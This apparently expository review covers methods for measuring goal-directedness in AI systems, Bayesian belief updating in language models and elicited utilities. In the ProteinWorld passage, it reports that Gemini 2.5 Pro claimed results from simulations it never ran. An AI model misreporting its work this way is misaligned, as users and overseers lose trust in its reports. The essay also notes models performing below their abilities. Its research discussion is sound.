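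An ideal Bayesian would take a weighted average of the octopus's usual position and the centre of the dots. The centre of eight dots has one eighth of the variance of a single dot, so for the octopus that wanders more, the weight on the dots should be:

at 3 per cent: 2.5² ÷ (2.5² + 3² ÷ 8) ≈ 0.85

at 6 per cent: 2.5² ÷ (2.5² + 6² ÷ 8) ≈ 0.58

For the other octopus, the weight on the dots should fall from 0.47 for the familiar dots to 0.18 for the new ones, but participants did not rely on the new dots significantly less. A badly learned prior does little to explain this, because the weight should fall under any prior except one so broad that it hardly matters.

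In a second experiment, Kiryakova and colleagues told participants that one octopus varied its position more than the other. This time participants gave the new, widest dots less weight, but still far more than the ideal. In a third experiment, participants saw all three kinds of dots from the start and still relied too much on the widest ones, so novelty did not fully explain the error.

Passing a transfer test is weaker evidence about a neural network than about a learner with a rigid table. A network might learn a smooth rule in training, such as relying less on more scattered dots, and this rule would carry over to a new level of scatter even if the network represented no prior. The size of the change is therefore more informative than its direction, because a rule that only reduces the weight on the dots is unlikely to bring it down to 0.58 for one octopus and 0.18 for the other.

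### A rival without goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Whether it helps depends on the alternative description we compare it with. Orseau, McGill and Legg made this comparison explicit in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They defined an agent by the goal it pursues and a device by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, then used Bayes' rule to calculate which was the more probable explanation of a system's movements.

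Orseau and colleagues studied a triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons, and it took the best step except for occasional errors. A device reacted only to its last move and what was in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves in response to each, so even without errors there are about 280 trillion possible devices. They gave agents and devices a prior probability of one half each, and averaged over the possible goals, reactions and error rates within each group.

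The table shows how surprising some of the triangle's paths were under each explanation. Surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability, so lower is better, and a surprise lower by 1 means the path is about 2.7 times as probable.

| Path | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
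| In circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| At random | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, slightly |

The walk to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device, so a goal predicts it better than a device's reactions do. For the wall-following triangle, the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts its path at least as well as a desire to avoid walls, and needs no goal.

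The verdict depends on which devices are in the comparison. If they include every possible computer program, one of them will compute and carry out the best plan for reaching the magenta balloon, so the agent description can be favored only if it is shorter. A verdict of "agent" also doesn't establish how the system works. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network plays well even without searching ahead, and is in that sense purely reactive, but the simplest way to predict it is to assume that it wants to win.

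### A penalty for flexibility

The triangle ran in circles for 25 steps. The all-or-nothing utility function fits this path perfectly. But to use such functions for prediction, the describer would have to allow for one for every possible path before seeing which path occurs. With four moves at each step there are 4²⁵ paths. If the describer considers all of them equally likely, the surprise is:

25 × ln 4 ≈ 34.7

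This is exactly the surprise from guessing each move at random. The devices had a surprise of 18.0, so the path was about 17 million times as probable under them. The all-or-nothing function fits the path afterwards only because the describer would have accepted any path, and averaging over all possible paths cancels that advantage.

Allowing an agent to change goals can improve the description, even with a penalty for the added flexibility. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned away to the green one. The surprise was 92.1 for an agent with a single fixed goal, worse than the 64.5 for a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed changes of goal, the surprise for an agent dropped to 30.3 and "agent" became the better explanation. They limited this freedom by making a change of goal less likely over time. For an agent that never changes its goal, the option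 adds at most ln 26, or about 3.3, to the surprise after 25 steps. If changes of goal carried no penalty, an agent description could fit any path as a series of short trips.

### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score for how well a given utility function predicts a system's actions. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

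MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln P(action | situation) − ln(1 ÷ number of available actions) ) ]

*P* is the probability that the utility function gives to an action. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and *E* is the average over its actual behaviour. To avoid assuming that the system is perfect, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success it might have, and for each level use the most random behaviour that achieves it. For a single decision, this is the softmax rule applied to expected utilities multiplied by a number that represents the system's competence. "Max" means choosing the level that gives the best predictions.

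Suppose that a system has four possible actions and the utility function gives the one it takes a probability of 0.9. That step contributes:

ln(0.9 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 1.28

If a utility function gives an action a 90 per cent probability and its predictions are accurate, the system will choose something else in one case out of ten, and those cases lower the utility function's average score. With the remaining 10 per cent spread evenly over the other three actions, the average is about 0.95. The highest possible score for one choice among four is ln 4, or about 1.39. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse with two ways to go heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time and scores 0.19, while a mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69.

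The score measures evidence of a goal, so it depends on how hard the goal is to reach by accident. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues gradually enlarged the target area of an agent that always acted optimally. Its score for reaching that area fell because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. But its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares of the target, as if only those squares were rewarded.

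A system that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance would distinguish the two. A more serious weakness is that the score depends on which outcomes the utility function may refer to. Any system that acts without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, which is the all-or-nothing function again. They therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative.

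The score also applies only to the situations where it was measured, and it compares the goal only with chance. A triangle that just follows walls but always ends up at a balloon could score well for the goal of reaching the balloon. So even a high-scoring description still has to be tested in new situations and against a serious rival.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) suggests a definition that is easier to compute. Under this definition, behaviour is goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which reward only a few situations.

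### Separating ability from effort

A system may fail to reach a goal because it is not pursuing the goal, or because it is not able to reach it. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieved with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result with its abilities − random result)

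In one task, a language model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about a tenth of the height. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose the model would average 17 cm if it measured as well as it could, but it actually averages 16.5 cm. It then improves on random choice by 1.5 cm out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

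Everitt and colleagues derived the figure for the best result from a separate test in which each model only estimated the height of one block. They recorded the model's errors, then simulated 10,000 tower-builders that made errors of the same size and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They therefore measured the model's ability outside the task in which they judged its effort. They did the same for three other tasks: dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building such towers despite random slips and irrelevant text, and a combination of everything.

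The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. No model clearly achieved a full score on the two tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when asked only for the blocks' heights. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure them several times, and went ahead without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

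Difficulty with longer conversations was not the main reason the Gemini models did worse when left to organise the task themselves. They generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so results on one task predict the ranking on another. This is a modest kind of transfer, since all four tasks involved stacking blocks.

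The method assumes that models try harder on the small tasks than on the large ones. If a model is careless with single blocks too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The score also measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the instructions. If a developer trained the model to keep its answers short, it may be trading accuracy for brevity and pursuing both goals consistently. To test that explanation, researchers could estimate from one task how strongly a model avoids further measurements, then predict how many it will take in another.

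### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. Some of their examples concern goals that a system cannot affect. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, the mouse counts as an optimal seeker of black holes.

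MEG is zero when a system has no influence on the outcome, as with a mouse in a maze without cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so everything the mouse does there is equally directed towards cheese. But zero seems right for a measure of evidence, since we can't learn whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it in a maze that has none.

The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or relief from hunger. All these goals predict the same run. An experimenter can separate some of them by offering a different cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand, but finer distinctions will always remain. So no experiment can identify a single goal, but one can settle a distinction that matters for a particular purpose, such as whether the mouse will leave bread alone.

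Prediction is harder in practice when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and a mouse that walks away may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a limitation for AI systems that work alongside people and other AI systems.

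They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is limited evidence about agents, because sorting data points barely counts as pursuing a goal. The experiment also didn't test the common method of examining a network's activity while it runs, which Arghal and colleagues used on their grid-walking language model.

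Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a formal model and a system, not a property of the system alone. That is largely right, and Orseau and his colleagues called their own definition of agency relative. But once the describer has chosen the outcome, the rival and the new setting, the describer no longer affects whether the prediction comes true. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such scores can be useful in practice if researchers state the assumptions behind them, but they would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents.

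### Moving the exit

Suppose a robot enters a building where the corridor splits left and right. The exit is at the end of the left branch, under a green sign visible from the junction. In 50 runs, the robot turns left 45 times. One observer says it seeks the exit, and another says it follows the left wall. Both descriptions allow for a 10 per cent error rate, so they give every run the same probability. Each scores about 0.37 per run above chance, out of a possible 0.69, and a thousand more runs would not distinguish between them.

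The experimenter now moves the exit and its sign to the end of the right branch. The observers have to agree beforehand on what the robot believes, because a robot that seeks the exit should still turn left if it does not know the exit has moved. They therefore check in separate trials that the robot can detect the sign from the junction and treats it as marking the exit. They also keep the error rate at 10 per cent.

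The probability of a right turn is now 0.9 if the robot seeks the exit and 0.1 if it follows the wall. If the two descriptions start out equally probable, one right turn makes the exit-seeking description nine times as probable as the other, and two make it 81 times as probable. A left turn shifts the odds by a factor of nine in the other direction.

The observers should record which way the robot turns first as well as whether it gets out, because a robot that follows the left wall will also find the new exit. It will go to the end of the left branch, come back along the opposite wall and continue into the right branch.

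Even a robot that turns right every time might be heading for green signs, just as the warehouse robot might be heading for red doors. To find out, the experimenter could hang the sign over a cupboard in the left branch and leave the exit on the right unmarked but in plain view.

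## Do language models update their beliefs by Bayes' rule?

Psychologists who model people as Bayesians often have to guess the prior, because nobody has a record of everything a person has seen. A language model's developers have its training text, which they can search or, for a small model, write themselves. This settles the prior before the test begins. The updating is also easy to observe. A model that reads a few examples in its prompt (the text someone gives it) often picks up the task at once, with no change to the numbers that make up the network. Researchers call this in-context learning, and most studies of Bayesian updating in language models are about it.

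### Training data as the prior

When GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, receives the text "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", it rates "Polish" as the most probable next word. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked why a system trained only to continue ordinary text can do this. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), they were the first to give a Bayesian answer.

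Their answer is that every training document has a hidden type, which they call a concept. Biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model can predict the next word well only if it works out from the earlier words what kind of document it is reading, and the same skill then works on the prompt:

P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(next word | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

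The sum runs over all concepts, and the prior probability of a concept is its share of the training documents. Suppose one document in ten follows a name with a nationality and the other nine follow it with an occupation. If each example in the prompt is 20 times as probable in the first kind of document as in the second, one example raises the probability of "nationality" from 0.1 to 0.69, and a second raises it to 0.98.

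The complication is that a prompt does not look like a training document. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump can mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the most probable answer is still the right one, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. Longer examples help, because each one brings only one jump. The proof assumes that:

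- Each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a token from each. The concept sets the odds of the moves.
- The language model has learned the distribution of the documents exactly.
- The prompt's concept occurs in the training documents.
- The marker between examples, such as a line break, is not much more likely under one concept than another, and examples start much as text after such a marker does in training.
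- The prompt's concept makes no move and no token impossible.

If documents come from a mixture of concepts, the correct probability of the next word is a Bayesian average over those concepts. A model that has learned the distribution of documents exactly must therefore produce that average. The argument depends mostly on this assumption of exact learning, and experiments are needed to show whether a real network comes close.

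Xie and colleagues therefore wrote their own training data, 1,000 documents drawn from five concepts. Networks trained on them did better as the prompt contained more examples and longer ones. Networks trained on a single concept did not learn from examples at all. Nor did the usual network when the prompts came from five concepts that were missing from its training. Bayes' rule requires that last failure, since a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The researchers could predict it only because they knew the prior. (A network that had merely memorised five ways of continuing a text would fail too, so the result does not single out Bayes.)

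Putting the same four examples in a different order changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, which fits the Bayesian account less well. An exact predictor might also be sensitive to order here, because each part of these documents depends on the part before it, but the proof doesn't estimate how sensitive.

### How close training can get to the Bayesian predictor

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, studied prompts that list inputs and noisy outputs of an unknown function and ask for the output at a new input. The function comes from one of several families, such as straight lines. If we score predictions by their squared error, the expected error has two parts:

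expected error = average squared gap from the Bayesian prediction + posterior variance

Suppose the examples leave the true value equally likely to be 2 or 6. The Bayesian prediction is the mean, 4, and its expected squared error is 4, the lowest possible. A model that predicts 5 is off by 3 or by 1, so its expected squared error is (9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5. The extra 1 is the squared difference between the model's prediction and the Bayesian one.

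This equation holds for any predictor, even one that ignores the examples, so it does not show that language models are Bayesian, despite the paper's title. The informative result is an upper limit on the gap, and this limit shrinks as the network trains on more and longer prompts. To prove it, Wakayama and Suzuki assume that the functions and inputs are bounded, that the examples are independent once the function is fixed, and that test prompts come from the same mixture as training prompts. They also assume that the Bayesian prediction changes smoothly with the examples and that training finds the best-fitting network.

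Wakayama and Suzuki also assume a simplified transformer. Transformers, the design behind most language models, normally learn how much weight to give each earlier token. This one gives every example equal weight, so the order of the examples cannot affect its predictions. The limit therefore does not apply to networks whose predictions depend on order. Wakayama and Suzuki trained an ordinary transformer as well, on a mixture of two families, and its errors closely tracked those of the exact Bayesian predictor. They also showed that if the test inputs differ from the training inputs, the gap can grow in proportion to the difference.

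There is good reason to expect a network trained on a known mixture of tasks to predict roughly like a Bayesian with that mixture as its prior, at least on similar tasks. Researchers have also compared the internal activity of small networks of this kind with exact posteriors. But nobody can write down the mixture of concepts on the internet, so a test of a commercial model has to work for any reasonable prior or supply the prior itself.

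### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that works for any prior. It applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. A Bayesian agent that treats the flips as exchangeable must satisfy the martingale property, which means that the average of its future predictions must equal its present prediction.

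Suppose an agent starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias and sees three heads and one tail. Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip. If that flip is heads, the probability rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, it falls to 4/7. The average is:

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3

Another agent might also give heads a probability of 2/3, but move to 0.8 after heads and 0.6 after tails. Its next prediction would average 0.73, so it could become more confident of heads just by simulating flips.

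Falck and colleagues illustrate the danger with a drug trial of 100 patients. Halfway through, the company asks a language model to simulate results for the remaining 50 many times, and stops the trial if the drug usually looks ineffective in these simulations. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, the decision depends partly on that drift.

In each experiment, the researchers gave a model a series of results, had it continue the series many times, and checked whether the continuations drifted further than those of a reference Bayesian model. They tested models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

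- **Coin flips.** After 50 observed flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more. The main exception was GPT-4, for two of the three coins. When they generated 100 more, failures were much more frequent.
- **Numbers from a bell curve.** After 100 observed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed over the next 50.
- **Patients described in words.** A symptom raised the chance of disease from 0.3 to 0.7. After 80 patients, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated over the next 40.

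The choice of prior hardly matters here. With 50 observations, replacing the reference prior with a very different one moved the limits for passing by about 0.0001. The length of the continuation matters more. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step has a 22 per cent chance of going wrong within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations, and the failures on these, especially on the bell curve, are the strongest part of their case.

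The failures rule out a Bayesian that treats the data as exchangeable. The claim needs some such restriction to be testable. A language model's next-token probabilities together assign a probability to every possible text, and each prediction is the conditional probability of the next token given the text so far. Every language model, even an untrained one, is therefore a perfect Bayesian with a prior over whole texts. The martingale test avoids this triviality by assuming that the order of the data is irrelevant. But a model that fails the test might still be a Bayesian whose prior allows for the coin being swapped repeatedly.

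### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction for such data. They measure how much worse the predictions are in bits, where predicting a fair coin flip has an error of one bit. After 256 observations of a binary outcome, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B had 0.020 bits more error per prediction than a Bayesian predictor, and the 14B version had 0.011 bits more. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions, shuffling the worked examples typically moved the 7B model's probability for the right answer by less than two percentage points.

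Any sensible predictor does well after 256 observations, though, so this is weak evidence for Bayesian updating in particular. Chlon and colleagues therefore added a comparison with a predictor that sets each symbol's probability to its frequency so far. With four possible symbols and only four observations, the 7B model's predictions, averaged over different orders, were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the frequency predictor's by 0.76 bits. But the frequency predictor is easy to beat, because it gives zero or almost zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared.

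A better rival rule adds one to each count before calculating the frequencies. The models' predictions were about as close to this rule as to the Bayesian reference. Chlon and colleagues expected this, because adding one gives the same predictions as Bayesian updating from a uniform prior. A simple counter can make these predictions without representing any hypotheses. The experiment therefore supports saying that the models predict as if they used Bayes' rule, but comparing them with these rivals cannot show that they actually use it.

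### Is the discount factor a discovery or a rescue?

If a model suspects that the coin may change, it should give old flips less weight. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, described models in these terms. Before each new observation, they raise the old posterior to a power γ, the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1:

new prior ∝ (old posterior)^γ

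If γ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. If γ is 0.9, each observation loses a tenth of its remaining weight at every step. After ten steps it counts for about 35% as much as a new one, and all past observations together never count for more than ten new ones.

Zhang and colleagues showed versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B a sequence of 100 die rolls in which the favoured face changed at roll 51. In a second task, the models saw numbers whose average dropped from 2 to −2 at the same point. The researchers then fitted a discount factor, γ, to each model's predictions over the whole sequence. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model, and the remaining mismatch was typically under 13 per cent of the total error. The researchers concluded that the models are principled updaters that discount old evidence.

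As it stands, this result is closer to saving the Bayesian description than to confirming it, because the researchers chose the factor to fit the same predictions that it describes. They also allowed no value above 1, so they could not have found a model that gives old evidence too much weight. The 13 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the total error includes the distance between the best-fitting description and the truth, and the model's share therefore shrinks as that description gets worse at predicting the die.

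Discounting was also sensible in these tasks. A Bayesian who knows that dice sometimes change will drop old rolls once the new ones look different, without needing a fixed discount factor. A running average that favours recent rolls would make much the same predictions as the discounted filter, without using beliefs of any kind.

Still, one adjustable number for 100 predictions allows only modest freedom, far less than a utility function that can fit any history. Zhang and colleagues also report that each family of models discounted at a characteristic rate across the two tasks. We would expect this if the factor were a real trait of the model, although they fitted it separately for each task.

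A transfer test could settle this. Researchers could fit γ on the changing die, then use the same value to predict the same model's behaviour with a coin that never changes. If γ is 0.9, the model should stop becoming more certain after a few dozen flips, whereas a Bayesian who allows for occasional changes would keep gaining confidence for much longer.

Falck and colleagues measured how fast models become more certain about a coin whose bias never changed. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 gained certainty more slowly than a Bayesian would, as discounting predicts. But Mistral 7B, which was in both studies, came fairly close to the Bayesian rate. This suggests, though only weakly because the two studies measured different things, that the discounting may depend on the changing data as much as on the model.

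### Larger models update more consistently, but too little

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, left themselves no prior to choose, because they measured each part of Bayes' rule separately in the model's own token probabilities. In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The researchers measured:

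1. how probable the model finds each author's name before the evidence (the prior);
2. how probable it finds the evidence after each name (the likelihood);
3. how probable it finds each name after the evidence (the posterior).

Under Bayes' rule, the log odds between the authors should change by the log likelihood ratio. Each measurement uses a different text, so the model can easily fail this test.

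Across 6,460 such cases, the correlation between the required and actual changes ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The correlation rose steadily with model size in almost all of the five families. All the models were base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants.

The correlation measures whether larger changes occur where Bayes' rule requires them, but not whether they are large enough. For the models whose figures the paper lists, the changes were too small, averaging between 30 and 48 per cent of what the rule required. In the medical example, a positive test result should multiply the odds of illness by 99.5. A doctor who made only 40 per cent of that change on the logarithmic scale would multiply the odds by 99.5^0.4, or about 6.3. This would raise the probability of illness from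 0.5 per cent to 3 per cent, when it should rise to 33 per cent.

Imran and colleagues do not know why the models' probabilities moved so little. They found the shortfall was related to how improbable the evidence sentences were, which suggests the wording may be partly responsible. They also note that the probability a model assigns to a string of words may not reflect the belief it would act on.

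### Stated probabilities, with and without working

Researchers can also ask a model for its probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first checked whether the answers were consistent with one another, using the idea of a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives one team a 0.6 chance of winning a match that cannot be drawn, and gives the other team 0.5. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the first team wins, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on the second. If it buys both, it pays $1.10 and gets back $1 whichever team wins.

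The researchers asked three models about future events and looked for three kinds of inconsistency: probabilities that do not add up to one, a narrower event rated more probable than a broader one that includes it, and different probabilities for the same event described in two ways. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, the models were inconsistent more than half the time on almost every measure. Asking all the related questions in one chat reduced the rate to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and to one case in 30 for Google's newer Gemma 4 31B.

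Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs shared across chats. Within a single chat, a model's earlier answers are part of its input, so it can make the next answer fit them. Separate chats are a more relevant test for predicting what a model will do elsewhere, and the models did badly on that test.

The researchers then tested updating in an invented science called ProteinWorld. The prompt describes eight fictional classes of protein and gives the prior probability of each class and the likelihood of every experimental result for each class. The model chooses experiments, sees the results and reports its posterior. The priors and likelihoods in the prompt determine the correct posterior, so any other answer is a mistake.

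When they answered without writing out their working, all five models tested made large errors after only a few experiments. By the end, they gave the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. The three newer models could also write out their working first, and when they did, their posteriors were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B found the right protein as reliably as the ideal agent.

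In a harder version, the posterior has no exact formula and requires a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but it could not run code and reported results from simulations it had never run. When given access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

Filbry and colleagues also had the models play Twenty Questions about animals, and judged each model against its own estimates of how likely each animal was to fit each answer. Writing out the working helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

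These results show that recent models can calculate a posterior when asked. They are weaker evidence that models update this way when nobody mentions probabilities, such as when deciding whether to trust a web page. Similarly, a person who can work through the medical example on paper may still panic after testing positive.

### Training a model to be Bayesian

Developers can also train models to behave in a Bayesian way. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model suggests one of three flights, then learns which one the user preferred. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. A separate program, the Bayesian assistant, starts from a known prior over these preferences and updates it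 after every choice.

The study compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B. One had no extra training, one was trained on the flights users chose, and one was trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The version trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84 per cent of the time, and the version trained on users' choices agreed with it 69 per cent of the time. The original model agreed with it close to a third of the time, the rate expected by chance.

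A model trained to copy the assistant predictably agrees with it more often, so the variations are more informative. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, as Bayes' rule requires. Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one also made little difference, but replacing three made both models agree with the assistant less. When the models chose wrongly, they gave more probability on average to the assistant's second choice than to its last. The averages were 52 and 17 per cent for the Bayesian-trained model, and 48 and 26 per cent for the model trained on true choices.

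The experiment shows that a language model can learn to behave much like a Bayesian with a particular prior in a particular task. All the variations involved the same kind of flights and users, so they do not show that the model would update well about medicine or the weather. Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for the beliefs inside the network, because different beliefs can lead to the same recommendation.

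### Why the results disagree

These studies asked different questions, so their seemingly conflicting findings may be compatible. The table shows how each study obtained the model's belief, where the prior came from, and what counted as success.

| Study | Source of the belief | Source of the prior | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | continuations the model generates | any reasonable prior will do | no drift |
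| Chlon and colleagues | next-token probabilities | a standard prior, chosen by the researchers | few extra bits |
| Zhang and colleagues | next-token probabilities | a standard model, with a discount factor fitted afterwards | small remaining mismatch |
| Imran and colleagues | probabilities of names and phrases | the model's own, measured separately | high correlation |
| Filbry and colleagues (ProteinWorld) | probabilities the model states | given in the prompt | small distance from the exact posterior |
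| Tsvilodub and colleagues | recommendations | the Bayesian assistant's | agreement with the assistant |

Some of the conflict arises because the studies measure success differently. A model that always moved its log odds by 40 per cent of the right amount would have a perfect correlation on Imran and colleagues' measure, but Filbry and colleagues would find it far from the correct posterior. Imran and colleagues suspect that this difference explains why an earlier study, which measured errors, found GPT-4 no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5. Similarly, Falck and colleagues and Chlon and colleagues agree that order effects exist, but even a small drift is enough to fail a test of exact Bayesian prediction, including one that makes each prediction worse by only a hundredth of a bit.

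How researchers obtain the belief matters just as much. Filbry and colleagues found that the same model could be badly wrong when it answered directly but almost exact when it wrote out its working, or inconsistent across several chats but consistent within one. Anyone who says that a model "believes" something with a probability of 0.7 therefore has to specify which procedure produced the number. None of these six studies gave one model the same evidence and then compared its token probabilities, its stated probabilities and its choices. If the three diverged, a prior estimated from one would predict the others poorly.

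## Do language models have utility functions that predict what they do?

Researchers usually try to find out what a language model values by asking it to choose between two described outcomes. They repeat this for thousands of pairs and fit numbers, called elicited utilities, to the answers. These utilities have more content than the all-or-nothing utility function, because a few hundred of them have to account for a very large number of choices. It is less clear whether they predict anything other than answers to more questions of the same kind.

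### From choices to numbers

The best-known study of this kind is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed each model two short descriptions, labelled A and B, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked it to reply with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, then recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

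They turned these shares into utilities with a Thurstonian model, which supposes that the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next. It follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the model picks whichever outcome happens to be higher at the time:

P(x over y) = Φ[ (μ of x − μ of y) ÷ √(σ² of x + σ² of y) ]

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below z. The model is the random-utility model behind softmax, with bell-curve noise instead of Gumbel noise.

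Suppose every outcome has a variance of 0.5, so the square root of any two variances' sum is 1. If a model picks a parrot over a bicycle 84 per cent of the time, the parrot's mean must be higher by 1, because Φ(1) is about 0.84. If it picks a piano over the parrot 84 per cent of the time, the piano's mean must be higher than the parrot's by 1. The model should then pick the piano over the bicycle about 98 per cent of the time, because Φ(2) is about 0.98. If it does so only half the time, these means and variances are wrong. In practice, a computer finds the means and variances that best fit all the recorded shares at once, and the researchers check them on pairs they left out.

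The method infers the gaps between utilities from how inconsistent the answers are, as in the example of the person choosing between two routes, so the gaps depend on the assumed noise. The researchers also average over both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent between all outcomes. A preference for the first option therefore never shows up as an inconsistency.

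### Consistency grows with size

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. These make 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked only about the pairs likely to be most informative. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, these appeared in less than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each choice were made by tossing a coin.

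Next, the researchers tested whether a lottery's utility matched the expected utility of its outcomes. They added lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and fitted a utility to each as if it were one more outcome. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 2, this lottery should have a utility of 1. The average gap between fitted and expected utilities shrank as models became more capable. The same was true for lotteries with unstated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, whose utility should be an average over the possible candidates.

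The researchers also tested whether models value some situations as steps towards others. They described 20 small scenarios in which two starting situations led to two final ones with various probabilities, then looked for rewards on the final situations that would explain the utilities of all four. The fit was better for larger models. The researchers chose the rewards after seeing the utilities, which might have made a good fit too easy, but the fit became poor when they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones.

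Only one of these tests used a format other than multiple choice. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that option more than 60 per cent of the time. The utilities did transfer to a new format, though the answers were still only hypothetical choices.

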